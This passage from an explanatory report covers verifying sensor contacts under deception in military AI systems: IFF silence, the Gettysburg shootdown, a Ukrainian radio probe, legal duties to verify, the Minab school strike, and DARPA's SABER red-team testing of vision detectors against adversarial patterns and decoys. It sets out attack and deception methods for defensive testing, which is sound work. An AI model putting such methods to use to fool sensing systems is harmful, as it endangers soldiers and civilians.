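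| Open the original imagery | Nothing, if a physical decoy is in view | Seconds, if the link can carry it | Very little |
| Look from another angle | The object's other sides and its shadow | Seconds to minutes | The drone may have to fly closer |
| Use another kind of sensor | Heat, radar echo or radio signals | Seconds to an hour | A radar reveals itself when it transmits |
| Watch for movement | The behaviour of a crew or vehicle | Minutes to hours | The contact may act first |
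| Ask someone nearby | What that person can see | Minutes | Radio use, and danger to the observer |
| Send an identification query | A coded reply | Seconds | The query may reveal the sender |
| Provoke a response | A reaction at short notice | Minutes | The adversary learns that someone is interested |

Looking at the original imagery is usually the best first check because it takes so little effort. It can expose a symbol that someone has injected into the network without a supporting image, or a label that plainly doesn't fit the object, but it adds little against a good physical decoy. Getting a second angle is almost as easy if a drone is already overhead. At 20 metres per second and 300 metres from the contact, the drone can fly a quarter of a circle in about 24 seconds. The new view may reveal a flat dummy or weaken an adversarial patch, but a well-made inflatable looks right from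 every side.

An operator who doubts a contact can request another sensor, whereas the automated checks in the previous sections compare only the sensors already covering it. Watching for longer can also help, because a real battery needs people and supplies. A gun that nobody visits all day may be a decoy, although a well-hidden crew may also keep still.

A human report is independent only if the observer hasn't seen the same contact on the network. "What can you see at the edge of the wood?" is a better question than "Can you confirm the enemy gun?", because the second leads the observer to expect a gun.

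### Identification signals and silence

The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* separates question-and-answer identification from non-cooperative methods, which need no help from the contact. A valid reply to a question-and-answer system such as IFF is strong evidence of identity. NATO airspace doctrine now lists Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF, as the standard for entering a theatre of operations. Encryption makes a reply hard to forge, but an operator can infer no more from a missing reply than with unencrypted IFF.

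Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If the equipment is broken half the time without the crew's knowledge, friendly aircraft fail to reply 51% of the time, and silence is only about twice as likely from a hostile aircraft. A crew can check whether its equipment is working by querying an aircraft it already knows is friendly.

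The cruiser *Gettysburg* had lost several ways to check a contact when it shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jet and a second one were tagged "unknown". According to The War Zone, the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. The crew had fewer working sources than it thought. Investigators still judged the decision to fire wrong given the information available to the captain, so broken equipment doesn't fully explain it.

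Small drones are even harder to identify. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's air defence doctrine, notes that many have no IFF and that friendly and enemy drones may be identical.

### The radio call at Kotlyne

An operator can also provoke a contact into revealing itself. On the night of 5 January 2025, a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk needed to know who held a trench at Kotlyne that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day. The staff knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio, so Maurin, on a first mission there, pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

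Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person. All three began to check the trench. Maurin concluded that Russian soldiers held the position, had intercepted the call and had a prisoner. A detector might have reported only three people, and an immediate strike could have killed the prisoner.

The response was good evidence because the soldiers had little time to stage it and probably didn't know the call was a test. A thermal camera also captured it, separately from the radio. But this is one participant's account, and it doesn't show how often such calls work.

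Silence would have been much weaker evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the enemy holds a trench, and that a call draws soldiers out 60% of the time if the enemy holds it and 1% of the time if not. A response raises the probability that the enemy holds the trench to 98%, but silence lowers it only to 29%. The call also carried a risk. If Ukrainians had still held the trench, it would have suggested to the Russians that the defenders were in trouble.

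An opponent can also stage a response. Soldiers who suspect a trick can stay in their bunker or send out two men to make a strong garrison look weak. Maurin's side later pretended to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

Even apparent proof of a death can be false. In UNITED24 Media's *FPV Drones, Fake Death, Real Payoff*, Ukraine's military intelligence describes staging a drone strike on Denis Kapustin, the commander of a Russian unit that fights for Ukraine, and making a video of his apparent killing to deceive the Russian network that had ordered his assassination. The account comes from the agency that ran the operation, but it shows why an operator should ask whether the adversary expected someone to look. A probe is most informative when its timing surprises the adversary, and it becomes less informative each time a unit repeats it.

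### Fallback modes

A unit that suspects deception can switch to a slower method that relies less on the suspect part of the sensing chain. It might turn off the automatic labels and have people watch the video, or use voice reports and a paper map. If an analyst needs two minutes for each flagged contact, checking the 67 flags in the first example takes a little over two hours. With decoys there are 508 flags, which take about 17 hours. The unit therefore has to decide which contacts to check first, such as those close to friendly troops or those it is about to attack.

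The results of earlier checks can show when to switch. If 27% of flags are normally hostile, ten in a row will prove harmless about 4% of the time, and twenty in a row only about 0.2%. A run of twenty harmless flags is strong evidence that conditions have changed, even if nobody yet knows why.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require airspace plans to prepare for anything from slight to complete loss of the normal systems, including from electronic and cyber attack. When crews can't positively identify an aircraft by IFF, sight or sensors, they can use procedural identification. They assume the aircraft is friendly if it follows agreed routes, heights and times, and they may assume it is hostile if it doesn't and nothing else identifies it. This method needs no signal from the aircraft, but the doctrine acknowledges that an enemy can fly along a friendly corridor. Spoofed navigation could also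 push a friendly aircraft out of its corridor and make it look hostile.

Another fallback leaves the sensors alone and changes the rules for firing. Air-defence units work under a weapons control status:

- **Free** allows them to fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.
- **Tight** allows them to fire only at contacts they have identified as hostile.
- **Hold** allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

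U.S. Air Force doctrine lets air-defence commanders delegate authority over weapons control status to the tactical level. Moving from free to tight protects unidentified friendly aircraft and saves missiles that operators would otherwise fire at decoys. But it also protects enemy aircraft that are hard to identify, so tight is not always the safe choice.

### Marking a source as suspect

A deceived camera can still help to rule contacts out, unless the adversary is also hiding real targets from it. In the example with decoys, a contact that the system flags has only a 3.5% chance of being hostile, but one that it doesn't flag has just a 0.4% chance.

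A useful warning states which source is in doubt, for what kind of target, in which area and since when, such as "daylight detections of guns in the north valley, since Tuesday morning". The start time should be the last time someone confirmed that the source was working properly, because the deception probably began before anyone noticed it.

After a warning of deception, people also have to recheck the conclusions they have already drawn. A 2019 U.S. Army deception manual recommends a working group of intelligence analysts, planners, deception specialists and red-team members. The group works out what the enemy might want the commander to see, think and do, then directs sensors to confirm or rule out that plan. If it confirms a deception, it reviews past collection and analysis to find out which decisions the false information affected before proposing a response.

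The manual gives commanders four options: ignore the deception, expose it, exploit it or defeat it. A commander may outwardly ignore a known decoy so that the enemy doesn't learn how the army recognised it, or pretend to believe in it so that the enemy keeps spending effort on it. In either case, the army must still warn its own units that the contact is false. An adversary with access to the network could read that warning, so the army has to limit who sees it but still get it to the crews who might fire.

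### The legal duty to verify

Verification is also a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law, which would bind states that haven't joined the Protocol. The duty protects civilians, so it wouldn't have covered the Navy jets that the *Gettysburg* fired at.

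"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this as requiring an army to make a check if the expected benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay, danger to its own troops or a target that escapes. For example, skipping a 24-second drone orbit before attacking a launcher parked beside houses is hard to excuse, but a ship's crew has no time for such a check when a missile is 20 seconds away.

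On this reading, deception can change what the law requires. Wolf points out that halving a system's error rate helps civilians far more if the system is wrong about two targets in ten than if it is wrong about one in a hundred. If an enemy starts disguising launchers as farm lorries, more real farm lorries will attract suspicion, and a check that was optional may become obligatory. Dummy guns in an empty field don't have this effect, because attacking them harms no civilians.

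The duty also applies before the operator sees anything. The ICRC (2019) analyzed a commander's obligation to obtain information, and Queguiner treats Article 57 as a primary source for the precautions an attacker must take. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage, from deciding what counts as a target to finding the right building. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the building for another one, an error that careful legal work on the intended target couldn't prevent.

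A strike in February 2026 shows how old data can defeat verification without any deception. A US missile hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Σγούρδου (2026), relaying a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, gives the toll as 168 schoolgirls and says that US personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the target database. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, likewise says that the intelligence record had not been updated after the site changed. Frankel wrote in July that the full story was still unknown.

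If those accounts are right, a second system using the same database would have repeated the error. A recent picture would have been separate evidence if someone had compared it with the record. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires armed forces to learn from the strike and reform.

### Who decides when time runs out

The time available for checks depends on the contact's distance and speed and on how long the defence needs to respond:

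time for checks = distance / speed − time needed to respond

A drone 15 km away, approaching at 50 metres per second, will arrive in five minutes. If the defence needs one minute to respond, the operator has four minutes for checks. A missile approaching from the same distance at 250 metres per second leaves no time for checks. A parked lorry may not require a quick response. A deceiver can prevent verification with little effort by creating false urgency, so an operator who feels rushed should ask what would happen if the unit waited.

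US air-defence doctrine separates three powers. Identification authority allows a unit to classify a contact. Commit authority allows it to prepare, for instance by sending a fighter or aiming a weapon. Engagement authority allows it to fire. Preparing while somebody else checks the contact shortens the response, which leaves more time for verification. But the order to prepare must be unmistakable, because in Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, an order meant only to ready the launchers led to a launch.

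If time runs out before a contact is positively identified, somebody has to accept the risk of a mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this "remains a commander's decision". In their example, many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, and a commander may accept weaker identification and a higher risk of hitting friendly forces. Commanders can delegate the authority to fire, and every unit commander keeps the right of self-defence. Delegation is essential where an adversary can jam the link to headquarters, but it passes the decision to people who may have the least information. Those people need to know in advance what to do with an unidentified contact if headquarters doesn't answer.

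Analysts also need to know when to stop analyzing. In an intelligence manual, the U.S. Army (2020) calls time the most significant factor in analysis and tells analysts to identify when information no longer helps the commander's decision. Even a perfect identification is useless for the decision to intercept if it arrives after the last chance to do so, though it may help with the next contact.

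Verification should continue after a unit has fired. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't a military objective. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a much faster order might have come too late for the second jet.

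Units have to practise this together. The War Zone reports that the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. In its summary, the US Navy blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors didn't challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How to Challenge China's Military Deception Tactics* argues that US forces should make detecting deception a core skill at every level of planning. An exercise could test that skill by giving a crew a false track, a silent IFF system and a radio call that contradicts the screen, and timing how long someone takes to stop the engagement.

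## Testing for deception before systems are fielded

Developers usually judge a detector by its accuracy on pictures they set aside before training. Those pictures tend to resemble the training data, so the result shows how well the detector works when nobody is trying to deceive it, but in war the opponent controls much of what appears in the pictures.

Suppose a test set for truck detection contains three kinds of scene.

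| Scene | Share of test pictures | Trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 70% | 97% |
| Villages | 25% | 92% |
| Edge of a wood, under nets | 5% | 40% |

The detector finds 93% of the trucks overall, which is the average that ordinary testing measures. But an opponent will look for the conditions in which it performs worst, and one who guesses them can park every truck under nets at the edge of a wood, where the detector will find only 40%. Its worst detection rate may be lower than any figure in the table, because the test pictures don't include a newly computed pattern or a new type of decoy.

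A fixed set of attacks solves only part of this problem, because real adversaries adapt to the defence, as the attackers did in the adaptive tests described earlier. For AI security in general, NIST recommends competitions in which people try to break real models.

### What a test should measure

In a hypothetical trial of a camera system that warns a base's guards about approaching trucks, testers make 100 runs with a plain truck, 100 with a truck under an ordinary printed tarpaulin, and 100 with a truck under a tarpaulin bearing a computed pattern.

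| Result | Plain truck | Ordinary tarpaulin | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| System never reports the truck | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Median warning when it does | 90 seconds | 80 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Truck reaches the gate unchallenged | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Reporting only the 35% attack success rate would overstate the attack's effect. As in the decal study, the fair comparison is with the ordinary printed design, and the difference is 20 percentage points. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points either way.

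The last row shows the effect on the mission, which is smaller because the guards also watch the road. The two tarpaulins differ by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the trial can't show that the pattern helps a truck reach the gate. The loss of warning time may be more serious. If the guards need 30 seconds to close the barrier, a slightly better pattern could make many late warnings useless.

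Testers have to measure false alarms separately, over days of ordinary traffic. Otherwise the developer could improve the figures in the table by lowering the detection threshold, and the guards might get 30 false alarms a day instead of two.

A test should also measure how long the unit takes to notice the deception, switch to another method and restore the system to normal. Software that uses past data may not recover as soon as the attack stops. For example, a drone's trust score might stay low for hours after the drone has regained its true position.

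### The SABER programme

DARPA is trying to bring this kind of testing to military systems through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme is unrelated to the trust-scoring method of the same acronym described earlier. DARPA's web page *SABER* states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". This is DARPA's reason for starting the programme, not a result of it. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

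Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, thinks testers have concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argues that they have to consider everything involved in how an army develops and uses a system, including the surroundings, sensors and data links. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his briefing for possible contractors, marks eight points of attack, most of them outside the model (Bastian, 2025). The spoofed drone described earlier would get a perfect score on a test of its detector alone, even though it put the truck in the wrong place.

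SABER's red team will attack existing systems in two exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Helicopter-type drone |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imager, satellite navigation, lidar, radar and a measure of vegetation | Cameras, with an optional thermal imager |
| Normal performance | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Aim of the attack | Slow the vehicle down | Make the mission fail |

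Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least seven days. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will have to affect several sensors, with access ranging from white-box to black-box and beyond. The exercises cover models that classify or detect things but exclude language models, so they won't test the written commands described earlier.

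The briefing scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P, and the θs are weights that sum to one. If a vehicle normally averages 5 metres per second but averages 3 under attack, P is 0.6. For the drone, the briefing uses the failure rate as performance under attack. This would lower the red team's score when its attacks did more damage, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

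Time and cost belong in the score because a cheap attack is more dangerous than an expensive one that does the same harm. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful attack. Suppose P, T and C all start at 0.6 with equal weights, and the red team then halves its time and cost. R rises by 50%, beating the programme's most ambitious goal of 40%, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

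The briefing has no measure for false alarms, warning time or recovery, and it mentions no control. A self-driving vehicle may slow down for any strange object in its path, so without testing an ordinary object for comparison, the red team couldn't tell how much of the delay its pattern caused. DARPA also excludes defences from the programme's scope, although the red team will give the systems' developers feedback.

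In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques and tools for the assessments, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that covers physical attacks and includes field tests.

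No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA planned four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the programme's 24 months began with the BAE contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise in late 2027. The lack of results is therefore no evidence of how the tests are going.

### What the rules require

In the US Department of Defense, directives, instructions and manuals are binding, while guidebooks offer advice.

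The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. It requires realistic tests to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The directive doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what failure rate is acceptable. The 2012 version, which FAS described when it came out, already listed enemy cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

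Senior officials must also approve some of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In a letter sent on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department how it would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft-identification study described earlier, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s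 AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons.

A directive about weapons may not cover software that only labels contacts for an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that people still understand "autonomous weapon" to mean the drone or missile, and argues that the term should include software that selects targets and directs weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues for updating the definitions. But even the wider CSIS definition wouldn't include a headset that leaves the decision to the soldier.

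Two other binding documents have a wider scope. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) is a manual on operational tests of both AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so it can apply to a detector that does not fire weapons. It implements the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that covers operational testing of all defence systems.

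The advice is more recent, and programme offices are not required to follow it. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and completed another guidebook, on autonomous systems, that September (Department of Defense, 2025).

Britain and NATO put more emphasis on human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, which calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". JSP 936 is binding within the ministry, while NATO's principles are political commitments. Under NATO's reliability principle, members should test the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, but each country decides which attacks to test against and what standard a system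 must meet to pass.

### Why realistic tests are difficult

**Attack data are rare.** Developers can collect millions of ordinary pictures but few recordings of real deceptions. They can splice simulated attacks into real data, as Reifschneider did for boats, but these tests cover only attacks the tester thought of. Field trials are more realistic but slow. In the invented trial, testers would need about 490 runs with each of the two tarpaulins for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 11%. At ten runs a day, that would take more than three months, whereas a SABER experiment may last only a week.

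Test results are secret. Participants in the SABER exercises need security clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication. A list of successful attacks would help an enemy, which is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents allies and outside researchers from checking whether the tests were fair. Even basic facts can be hard to obtain. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09. By 2023 an official would confirm only that the process had started, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

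Congress may get more information than the public. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the panel approved the rules in 2026. According to NOTUS, the Senate's bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The department could also publish success rates and false-alarm rates without describing the attacks.

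**Models change after the test.** The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult, the tools for it are still emerging and models keep evolving. If a developer updates a detector every month, a nine-month exercise will end with results for several versions no longer in use. Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing when a weapon changes. Developers can quickly replay old attacks against each new version, but this mainly shows whether old weaknesses have returned. An enemy would compute a new pattern for the new version, so the red team has to do the same.

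CSIS recommends systematic analysis after each mission to learn where autonomous systems fail. It also warns that waiting has a drawback, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Fielding a system early and monitoring it closely may be reasonable for a surveillance drone whose operator can check the pictures. It is much harder to justify for a weapon whose mistakes could kill civilians before anyone learns from them.

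Tests may leave out the operator. An attack that fools the detector may fail because an operator notices it. The operator may also be overloaded with warnings, even when the software resists the attack. DARPA says that SABER will consider the decisions of a person supervising the system, but average speed and mission success don't show whether that person helped, did nothing or made things worse. Testers could find out by repeating some runs without the operator, or with an operator who sees only the labels.

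The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational cybersecurity tests to include representative users and realistic conditions, and says they may also cover training and tactics. A test of a headset's resistance to false labels should likewise use soldiers who are tired, busy and don't know when the attack will come.

### Which attacks to test first

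People who study these systems disagree about how much effort adversarial machine learning deserves compared with simpler threats.

Bastian and Gallego are among those who see the problem as urgent. Bastian worries that an enemy might use a cyber attack to reach a sensor and then corrupt the images the model receives. Gallego warns that a foreign power could manipulate a hastily fielded American system so that it kills allied troops or civilians. The host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. A single success could be enough to cause this, so even an attack that works one time in fifty would be dangerous.

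RAND's feasibility study concluded that patches are less of a risk than academic research implies and that cheaper methods exist. CSIS doesn't discuss adversarial machine learning, but it calls the link to a human operator the "one critical weakness" of today's uncrewed systems. If jamming cuts that link, most crash or drift off course, whatever their detectors can recognise. Decoys, jamming and spoofing have long been used in war, but nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, according to DARPA itself.

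That lack of demonstrations is weaker evidence than it seems. A patch that works leaves no detection in the log, whereas an inflatable gun leaves wreckage and a jammed drone loses contact. Few people have looked, either, since operational red teaming of AI didn't exist in 2025, according to Bastian's briefing. Still, computed patterns are easy for people to notice, so if armies were using them widely on vehicles in Ukraine, someone would probably have photographed them.

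For now, the evidence favours testing systems against decoys, jamming and false reports first. Enemies already use these methods, and a red team can stage most of them without knowing anything about the model. These priorities could change as armies respond to jamming by giving drones more autonomy. A drone that can't contact its operator has to rely on its own detector, and nobody will check the image before it acts. CSIS reports that no country has fielded a drone that performs every step by itself, but that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. Attacks on the model therefore deserve the most attention in drones that fly close to their targets and are meant to keep working without a link to their operator.

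SABER can settle only part of this dispute. It can compare a patch with a decoy, because both act on the model's perception and the score includes cost and time. But DARPA has excluded traditional jamming and cyber attacks whose effects don't involve the AI, so the exercises won't show whether an enemy would do better by cutting the link.
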